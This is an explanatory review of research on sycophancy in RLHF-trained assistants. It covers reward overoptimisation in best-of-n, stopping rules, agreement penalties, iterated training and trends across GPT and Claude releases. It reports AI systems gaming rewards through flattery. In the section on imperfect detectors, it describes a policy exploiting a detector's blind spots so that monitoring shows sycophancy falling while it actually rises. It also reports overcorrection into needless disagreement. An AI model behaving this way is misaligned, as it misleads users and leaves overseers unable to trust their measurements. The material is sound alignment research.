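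HedgeTune uses a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores to find the best n for best-of-n sampling. The true scores have to come from people or another trusted source. One batch is enough to evaluate every n, because best-of-n weights each response in proportion to uⁿ⁻¹, where u is its proxy-score quantile. Averaging the true scores with these weights gives the expected quality for any n.

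Suppose, as an invented example, that a response's true quality equals u, except that the top 1% of responses by proxy score are worthless. The expected quality is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

The expected quality of the selected response is 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.81 when n = 9 or 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100, which is worse than a single sample. The reward model scores 99% of responses correctly, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one of the worthless responses it overrates, which is then selected.

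The first peak in expected true quality as n increases may not be the highest. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would rule out a higher second peak, because it says expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. But they state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose responses have quality 1 if their proxy scores are between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 otherwise. Expected quality rises from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.30 at n = 3, falls to 0.03 at n = 20, and then climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Real reward models may rarely behave this way, but it is worth checking a few values of n beyond the first peak.

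Soft best-of-n is an alternative to limiting n that relies less on the highest score. It picks one of the samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With a large λ, it almost always picks the highest-scoring sample, and lowering λ spreads the choice more evenly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidate actions for robot-control models. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of the safety limits, so the benefit was modest.

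Another option is to lower the scores of unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell as n grew. With a penalty for unusual responses, accuracy kept rising. Like MOP, such a penalty would do little about answers that agree with the user if the policy already gives them often.

### Has anyone tested these rules on sycophancy?

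No published study seems to have trained an assistant on users' approval and then compared stopping rules by how sycophantic the assistant became. A stopping rule that combines a held-out win rate with a sycophancy ceiling also appears to be untested.

The closest test comes from Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, but their reward was designed to reduce sycophancy and used no human preferences. They trained small models on true-or-false questions in which the user stated an opinion. Five times in each pass through the data, they asked the model 100 validation questions with and without the user's opinion and recorded how often its answer changed. They kept the checkpoint with the fewest changed answers, as long as at least 90% of its answers were readable.

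For SmolLM3, the main model, the share of changed answers on separate test questions fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These figures show that the training worked, but not how much the choice of checkpoint contributed.

The rule failed on another model, Phi-3. Late in training, Phi-3 began to give the same answer to every question. Its answers therefore never changed under pressure, which gave it a sycophancy score of zero, but its accuracy was only about 50%. The rule selected a checkpoint from this stage. Mytsyk and colleagues instead picked an earlier one by hand, with a sycophancy score of 8% and accuracy of 84% under pressure. To do so, they had to look at the correct answers, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

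A measure of sycophancy can thus fail as a target in the same way as a reward. Either requiring a minimum accuracy or choosing the best win rate among checkpoints below a sycophancy limit would have excluded the collapsed checkpoint. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) used a similar safeguard to select models for a different experiment. It ranked candidates by sycophancy on 203 held-out prompts, rejected those that gave too many defective responses, and used another 197 prompts to check quality further. It chose among finished candidates and did not test when to stop training.

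Shapira and colleagues measured sycophancy at different values of n to test their theory, not to choose n. Sycophancy rose with n on some prompts and fell on others, so any single n for all prompts would be a compromise.

The runs by Mytsyk and colleagues also suggest that a developer shouldn't stop training the first time sycophancy rises. In four of the five experiments that used their type of reward, sycophancy rose at first, peaked at the second or third check, and then declined. Each experiment had only one run, so this could be noise, but their theory had predicted a temporary rise. A rule that ended training as soon as sycophancy crossed a ceiling could have stopped such a run before sycophancy began to fall. Using the ceiling to decide which checkpoints are eligible, and ending the run only if sycophancy stays above it for several checks, is safer.

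## Can the reward be corrected instead of stopping early?

A stopping rule limits sycophancy by ending all training, including training that still improves the assistant. If a policy is still getting better at explaining code when its agreement with false beliefs reaches the ceiling, the developer loses the later improvement in those explanations. The developer loses more with several reward models, because each has its own flaws and stops being useful at a different time. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on training for many tasks at once, describes a single stopping point for all tasks as impractical.

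The alternative is to change the reward so that agreeing with a false belief no longer pays, and then keep training.

### The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y).

As before, A is 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Prompts without a false belief keep their original reward. For a given prompt, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at or below its starting rate is

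λ = max{0, (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of exp(s × r) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. Optimisation favours agreement when m₁ is larger than m₀, and the penalty exactly cancels the difference.

In the earlier worked example, the policy agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.5s), so λ is 0.5 at any optimisation strength. With this penalty, both kinds of answer score the same and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising.

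The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing responses by the same amount, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL distance to the one ordinary RLHF would produce.

The right penalty λ can depend on s. In the earlier case, where corrections score higher on average but a few agreeing answers score very high, λ is zero at s = 1 and s = 2 but 0.47 at s = 3. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have used no penalty, even at s = 3.

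Calculating a penalty for each prompt takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting rate, but agreement on individual prompts can still change a lot. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on half the prompts and 0.5 lower on the other half, and the policy starts at 30% agreement on both. At s = 1, a penalty of about 0.05 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 40% on the first half and falls to 20% on the second.

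Neither version makes the policy less sycophantic than it was at the start. A developer whose SFT policy already agrees too often would need a larger penalty. In the worked example, λ = 1 would reduce agreement from 30% to 21% at s = 1.

These results are proofs about an ideal optimiser, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty. They consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy with a reliable detector of agreement. They leave open the harder question of whether a developer can do so without losing the other benefits of preference training.

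### Finding sycophancy inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty with best-of-n. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a reward model's internal activations to give each response a sycophancy score. They trained it on about 400 labelled examples, and it classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly. They then subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward, choosing the multiple so that the penalty varied 75% as much as the reward.

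They tested feedback sycophancy on 300 poems, with comments written by OpenChat-3.5, an open language model. GPT-4 judged how often a comment was more positive than one written for a user who gave no opinion, both when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it. A wider gap between the two rates means more sycophancy. Starling-LM, another open model, was more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points.

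As the number of samples per prompt increased to 32, the gap widened under the original reward model, UltraRM, and narrowed under the corrected reward. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, the gap already narrowed under the original reward, and it narrowed faster under the corrected one. A developer should therefore check whether a reward model favours sycophancy before correcting it.

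An early version of Papadatos and Freedman's probe, trained only on questions of opinion, gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, so it would have penalised an assistant for agreeing that the Earth is round. They then added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

The experiment was an easy test of the probe because some of the probe's training examples were comments on poems that a user liked or disliked, which is almost the same task. The non-sycophantic comments in those examples were more neutral, so the probe may also penalise praise that a poem deserves. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on overall quality to future work and tested only mild optimisation.

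### Holding each reward at a useful level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, deal with rewards that have several components. Each component has a proxy point, the level beyond which raising it lowers true quality. Their method tries to bring every component to its proxy point and no further.

They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of text quality, without human judges. Training on either reward alone made quality rise and then fall. The best combination of reward levels differed from the levels at which quality peaked for each reward separately, because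 the two rewards are correlated.

In the most successful version, the policy stays as close as it can to its starting point while meeting a target for each reward. The weight on each reward changes during training according to

change in weight ∝ target − current reward.

The weight therefore rises while the reward is below its target and falls once the reward exceeds it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

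This version outperformed PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had picked the best weights from ten trial runs. It also held up better when they trained three times as long, because the best fixed weights depend on the length of training. A simpler version that maximised the combined reward under a cap on each component did worse, probably because training was less stable.

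Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method needs good estimates of the proxy points. Finding them requires some access to true quality, as a stopping rule does. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model. With one reward, the method is close to early stopping, because it holds the policy at the reward level where quality peaked.

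Nobody seems to have tried constrained RLHF on sycophancy. A developer could set a target for the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this would limit only the amount of approval, and the policy could still get it through flattery. Flattery might even be the easiest way to reach the target, because it uses so little KL distance. The developer would also have to set the target using a measure of accuracy rather than users' approval.

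### Is it enough to give user ratings less weight?

The simplest way to correct the reward is to reduce the weight on user ratings. In the earlier made-up example, a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.2 and a weakened primary reward produced a total tilt of +0.03 towards agreement. Cutting the weight to 0.15 would bring the total to −0.015, so training would favour correcting the user again. But the cut would also weaken the ratings' other signals by a quarter, such as which answers failed to solve the user's problem. Subtracting 0.03 from the reward for agreeing answers would cancel the tilt without weakening those signals.

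Faults may also shrink more slowly than the weight on the signal that causes them. In Meta's live test, the moderate version put a third as much weight on hearts as the aggressive one but still produced about 60% as many extra goodbyes.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) suggests giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with appropriate correction of the user. The developer then has to recognise those cases during training, which is as hard as detecting agreement with a false belief.

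Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the preference data before fitting the reward model. A developer would grade each example by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user seems to disagreement and what the claim is about, and then rebalance the data where it rewards agreement too much. The grader would work on a fixed dataset, so the policy couldn't exploit the grader's mistakes directly, although the reward model could still learn some of them. They base the recommendation on their analysis of existing datasets and did not test it in training.

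### What if the detector misses some agreement?

An agreement detector is itself a proxy. Shapira and colleagues point out that a response can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying the user is right. They warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

Suppose the detector in the worked example recognises 90% of agreeing answers. Then 27% of the starting policy's responses are detected agreement, 3% are undetected agreement, and 70% are corrections. The penalty of 0.5 removes the advantage of detected agreement, but undetected agreement still scores 0.5 higher than everything else.

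| Optimisation strength s | Agreement the detector reports | True agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 30% |
| 3 | 24% | 37% |
| 10 | 5% | 87% |

This does not require the policy to understand the detector, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, which are now the ones the detector misses. A developer who monitored training with the same detector would see measured sycophancy fall almost to zero while actual sycophancy nearly tripled.

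Retraining the detector on the policy's latest responses might catch some of these answers. But Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. So the developer still needs people or an independent test to measure agreement, and a stopping rule in case it rises.

### Rewarding resistance to pressure but not to evidence

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used an agreement penalty in reinforcement learning, as one of five parts of the reward. For each question, they prepared two passages with opposing evidence. The policy saw one passage and faced a user who claimed authority and always asserted the same opinion. The reward favoured answers close to the model's answer about that passage without pressure from the user. A policy that ignored the evidence and always gave the same answer would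 score badly whenever the passage changed.

The agreement penalty applied to hedging as well as endorsing the user's opinion, because a policy can avoid open agreement by taking no position. Some early runs still collapsed into short, evasive answers, averaging fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this by first fine-tuning on answers given without pressure and then using a stronger KL penalty.

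Training reduced sycophancy in all five base models. On a separate benchmark where the user suggests a wrong answer, it fell by up to 17 percentage points, although training had not used that form of pressure. The models also responded more strongly to changes in the evidence. For Mistral-7B, the contradiction score between answers to opposing passages rose from 0.29 to 0.38 on factual questions. This result is less independent because the same language-inference model scored answers in both training and testing. The agreement penalty also applied when the evidence supported the user, so the other parts of the reward had to outweigh it.

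A developer can also replace the reward from human preferences. Mytsyk and colleagues, whose checkpoint rule appeared in the previous section, used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey scoring method in which respondents give an answer and predict what others will answer. They score well if their answer is more common than predicted and their predictions are accurate. The researchers treated several responses from the same model as answers from different respondents. This reward reduced sycophancy as much as one based on correct answers, without needing an answer key. But removing the prediction score eliminated the benefit, while training on that score alone kept much of it, and the researchers can't explain why. It is also unclear how the method would apply to open-ended advice.

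### Does the assistant still accept valid corrections?

Training against sycophancy can also teach an assistant to disagree with users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with the user then tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on data against sycophancy accepted it only 27–47% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, raised acceptance to 65–80%.

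Sycophancy may come from how models use information in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt a suggestion from a user and from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from both sources less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did: 21% against 78% for the user, and 27% against 98% for the reliable source. Opus may therefore look less sycophantic partly because it adopts fewer suggestions from any source.

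Part of that difference could reflect how readily each model changes its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore also tried to make individual models less sycophantic, using instructions and, in open models, changes to internal activations. The instructions warned only about the user, yet models also became less likely to accept reliable sources. The declines in sycophancy and in acceptance of reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones). In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections. None of these interventions changed a training reward, but a penalty on agreement could affect this shared mechanism.

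Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in training in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used DPO to teach four open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. They then measured how often the models gave in to such objections, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a relevant reference note. A second version of the training added examples of accepting good evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

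| Type of question | Resistance only: gives in to pressure | Resistance only: accepts evidence | Both lessons: gives in to pressure | Both lessons: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

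Overcorrection was severe on fact-checking but absent on lesser-known facts, so a developer has to test for it on each kind of question. Teaching both lessons removed most of the damage, though on maths it made the model give in more often than before. Results also varied by model. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in at the start, but training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four kinds of question.

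A developer who corrects the reward should therefore set a minimum rate for accepting well-supported corrections, alongside the ceiling on sycophancy. The test should include evidence from the user. On the maths problems, when the user presented the same note as their own claim, the Llama model trained only to resist pressure accepted it 53 points less often than before that training. The drop was far smaller when the note stood on its own.

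## Does sycophancy keep rising over successive training runs?

Many developers repeat preference training, a process called iterated RLHF. In each round, they have people compare the latest policy's responses, fit a new reward model to the choices, and optimise the policy again. Every few months they also release a new model, which may have a different pretrained base, data and reward.

Sycophancy could grow over repeated training rounds or over successive releases, but the two need different evidence. Each round trains the same policy in much the same way, so researchers can use theory and small experiments to study where repeated rounds lead. Successive releases differ in too many ways for that, so only tests of the released models can show a trend.

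### How much do repeated rounds help?

A reward model becomes unreliable when optimisation produces responses unlike the ones its raters compared. New comparisons of the latest policy's responses bring its training data up to date. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds, each with a new reward model, split a total distance d equally, each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) to the gold score. Together they give

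R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round over the same distance.

With the coefficients from the earlier example, α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single round to d = 10 reaches a gold score of about 3.1, while four rounds of 2.5 units each reach about 7.3. The single round adds 1.8 to the gold score over its first 2.5 units of distance, but only 0.1 over its last 2.5. Four rounds score higher because each one repeats that first stretch.

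The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds, so four rounds of 2.5 each leave the policy at d = 10. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL distance grew within single runs, and they left both assumptions for later work to test.

Later rounds of training may be less productive than the first, because in the project that produced HH-RLHF, a reward model predicted people's choices less accurately on responses from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. But a developer who keeps the old comparisons has more data each time, which should help. If a new reward model moves the policy in a new direction, the policy will end up closer to its starting point than the sum of the distances it moved in each round.

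The formula also has to fail when k is large. It gives a gold score of 16.9 for 100 rounds and 23.8 for 1,000, and the score keeps rising without limit because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round, but they don't know what that distance is.

Within these limits, rounds help most when the reward model is easy to exploit. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.3, four rounds would add 1.4 to the gold score instead of 4.2. Rounds don't reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to α, such as those from noise.

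### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF directly. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The team then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

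Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL distances in the versions that restarted each round from the SFT policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

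The average scores also hid part of the remaining gap between proxy and gold scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores, the distributions diverged again at large KL distances in every round.

The team varied three choices that a developer has to make in each round.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
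| Which reward model to optimise | The latest, a combination of all proxies' scores, or a model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies |
| Where the policy starts | The SFT policy, the last policy, or a point between the last policy and its own starting point | The SFT policy was the most reliable |

Pooling may have worked best because it gave the proxy more data, 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so recent data helped even when the amount stayed the same. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the proxies' scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round.

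The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the last policy, that policy was already overoptimised, and a better reward model couldn't correct it. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues think this happened because long optimisation had made the policy's responses less varied, which left few distinct responses for a new reward model to rank. Starting from a point between the last policy and the previous starting point worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

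Every round lasted the same number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well a developer would do by stopping each round near its peak and continuing from there. But Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters more for developers who don't go back to the SFT policy. The formula for k rounds also supports only limited conclusions, because it assumes that each round is short and continues from the last one.

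### What if the raters keep preferring agreement?

In this experiment the gold model both chose the better responses and scored the results, so its preferences were correct by definition. If it had favoured agreement with users, the proxy would have learned that preference more accurately with each round, and the gold model would have scored this as an improvement. The experiment shows that fresh comparisons reduce reward-model error, but it could not have detected rater bias.

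We can use Shapira and colleagues' theory to work out what a constant bias would do in an ideal case. We start with the earlier policy, which agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and assume that agreeing answers score 0.5 higher and that the optimisation strength is s = 1. We also assume that each round uses new raters with the same preference, and that the reward model learns that preference perfectly.

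If each round starts from the previous round's policy, and the KL penalty measures distance from that policy, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5 each round. Four rounds at s = 1 are then equivalent to one round at s = 4. If each round restarts from the original policy, only the last round affects the result.

| After round | Continuing from the last policy | Restarting from the original policy | Restarting, but with half the SFT examples written by the last policy |
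|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% | 48% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% | 51% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% | 53% |

In the theory, the result depends on which policy the KL penalty measures distance from, not on which weights training starts from. A developer who continues from the latest weights but still penalises distance from the original policy would also end at 41%.

The last column shows a case between the other two, in which each new model inherits some sycophancy from SFT examples that the previous model wrote. If each model agrees as often after SFT as its examples do, agreement levels off at about 55%, compared with 41% for a clean restart.

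Some of the stopping rules described earlier would also fail to stop a series of small steps. Each round in the second column moves the policy only about 0.03 nats from where that round began, and after four rounds it is only 0.45 nats from the original. Agreement rises by 10 to 12 percentage points per round, so a rule that allows increases of up to 15 points over the last policy would permit all four rounds, even though agreement more than doubles. Developers should therefore set sycophancy limits relative to the original policy, or as a fixed rate.

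Fresh ratings could even make the policy more sycophantic. If the first reward model underestimated how much raters like agreement, more data would correct that error and pass the raters' full bias on to the policy.

The same arithmetic can also make a policy less sycophantic. If answers that correct the user scored 0.5 higher than answers that agree, agreement would fall from 30% to about 5% over four rounds, each continuing from the last. If raters instead favoured agreement by 0.5 on a third of prompts, roughly the share in the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested, and correction by 0.5 on the rest, the policy would agree with 76% of false beliefs on the first group and 5% on the second after four rounds. The average would be 29%, close to the initial 30%, so a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that sycophancy had not changed.

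In real training, raters may grow tired of flattery once they see a lot of it, which would weaken their preference for it. Comparisons also become less informative as the policy becomes more uniform. When the policy agrees 30% of the time, 42% of random pairs contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, but only 8% do when it agrees 96% of the time, as it would after eight rounds. Pooling old comparisons with new ones would keep more of these mixed pairs, but it would also preserve the original raters' preference.

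The closest experimental evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, described earlier. They kept training their policy on ratings of its latest conversations, and its harmful behaviour became more extreme over the rounds. That fits the second column of the table, although the behaviour they studied was broader than agreement with false beliefs.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

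Sycophancy has both risen and fallen across released models. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. Its next major model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares three models on a fixed set of messages that resemble real ChatGPT traffic and might provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better.

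| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% |

The GPT-4o in this table was the most recent version, so the fall can't just reflect the withdrawal of the April update. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses to real users. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

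The comparison is most direct for gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's fast model. The slower gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, which has no score in the table, so the table doesn't show how sycophancy changed between OpenAI's reasoning models. The lower score of gpt-5-thinking may come partly from reasoning before it answers.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to a change in training. It scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This is a version of the approach in the previous section, correcting the reward instead of ending training early.

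Using a sycophancy score in training also makes later sycophancy scores harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't state whether the same scorer produced the reward and the test results. If the same scorer produced both, the policy could have learned forms of flattery that the scorer misses, and neither the fixed test nor the A/B sample would detect them.

Outside researchers have tested later models, though with different measures. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, mentions two studies. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

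These results point in the same direction as OpenAI's and come from people who did not train the models. But they concern vulnerable users and delusional beliefs, a small but serious part of sycophancy. They can't be added to the series from 0.145 to 0.052, and they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol agrees with ordinary factual mistakes less often than GPT-5 did.

OpenAI was still trying to reduce sycophancy in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a 29 October update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT that was intended to make answers shorter and less flattering. It applied to users on the free and Go plans and those who weren't logged in, while the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. Such an update may remove opening compliments without changing how often the model accepts a false claim, since sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement can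 vary separately.

### Successive Claude models

Anthropic has compared sycophancy across many of its releases, but not always against the same model. The comparisons below come from its own tests.

| Model | Compared with | Reported difference in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reinforced users' values somewhat more |
| Claude 4.5 models | Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–85% lower |
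| Claude Opus 4.7 | Earlier Claude models | Lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Markedly improved" |

The rise in the first row comes from a weak source, *Deconstruct* (2026), a machine-written commentary that quotes Anthropic's system card for Opus 4. If the quotation is accurate, one kind of sycophancy rose slightly. The figures for the 4.5 models come from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found Opus 4.7 less sycophantic than other companies' leading models.

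These changes can't be multiplied together to get a total decline, because the baselines differ and three of the four rows have no number. A model can also improve on its direct predecessor and still be worse than a larger model from the same company. For example, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but not as good as Anthropic's recent, more capable models.

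The independent experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, described earlier, suggests how large such differences can be. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic released the two models about a month apart. Half of those suggestions were correct, so the figures don't measure sycophancy alone. Still, a trend line through "Claude models" could rise or fall depending on which model size represented each generation.

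Anthropic reports that the improvement in Sonnet 5 came with slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Researchers have found a similar overcorrection when they train models to resist pressure. An assistant that flatters less by being more negative doesn't help a user who has a good idea.

Anthropic's headline results for its newest models mostly cover broader measures than sycophancy. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. In September, it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports results broadly similar to those for Opus 5 on user wellbeing and related safeguards.

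These results don't show that sycophancy fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 or rose in Mythos 5.1. An overall audit score combines many behaviours, including cooperation with misuse, and can change while sycophancy stays the same. However, Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims to have authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This is also a form of deference to users, but ordinary sycophancy tests look for agreement with opinions or wrong answers and would probably miss it.

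Assistants can still be less candid than people even when their sycophancy scores are falling. A Stanford study published in March 2026 compared 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with people. On personal dilemmas, the models took the user's side 49% more often than people did, according to Tom's Guide.

### What else changed between releases?

A lower score in a newer model could have many causes. OpenAI credits a new training reward for the improvement in GPT-5, and none of the comparisons above varied only when training stopped.

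One possible cause is a better-informed starting policy. If a new model agreed with false beliefs only 5% of the time before preference training, the same raters, reward and optimisation strength that raised the earlier policy's rate from 30% to 41% would raise this one's to 8%. Measured sycophancy would fall by four-fifths between the two releases, even though preference training raised it both times.

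Greater knowledge probably explains little of the fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. OpenAI reports that accuracy without web access on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 44% to 46%, a much smaller change than the one in sycophancy. But Yao and colleagues found that a model can also become firmer in its answers without knowing more, which some tests would record as a fall in sycophancy.

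In training GPT-5, OpenAI also worked to reduce factual errors and replaced blunt refusals with a method that tries to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allow. ChatGPT also gained a router, which decides whether the fast or the slower model answers a message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on several signals, including how often users prefer each response. Users' preferences can therefore still influence which answers people see, even if each model's training penalises sycophancy.

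Companies also change assistants between releases, for example by editing the system prompt, though OpenAI considers such edits less powerful than further training. In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and removed most of the detailed style instructions. Under the new version, models should adapt their tone to each person's preferences, which could reduce flattery for users who dislike it and increase it for those who don't. Benchmark results for one version of a model may not match what a free user of the app sees a month later.

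Developers also have stronger reasons to reduce sycophancy than they did before the GPT-4o update. Digital Trends reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT extremely accommodating. A company under this pressure is likely to test more, adjust its rewards and reject some candidate models at once.

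To measure a stopping rule's effect on sycophancy, a developer would need to save several checkpoints from one run and give them all the same sycophancy test, which must not have been used in training. The rule's effect would be the difference in scores between the checkpoint it selected and the one at the planned end of the run. Comparing either checkpoint with last year's model would mix that effect with the effects of everything else the company had changed.
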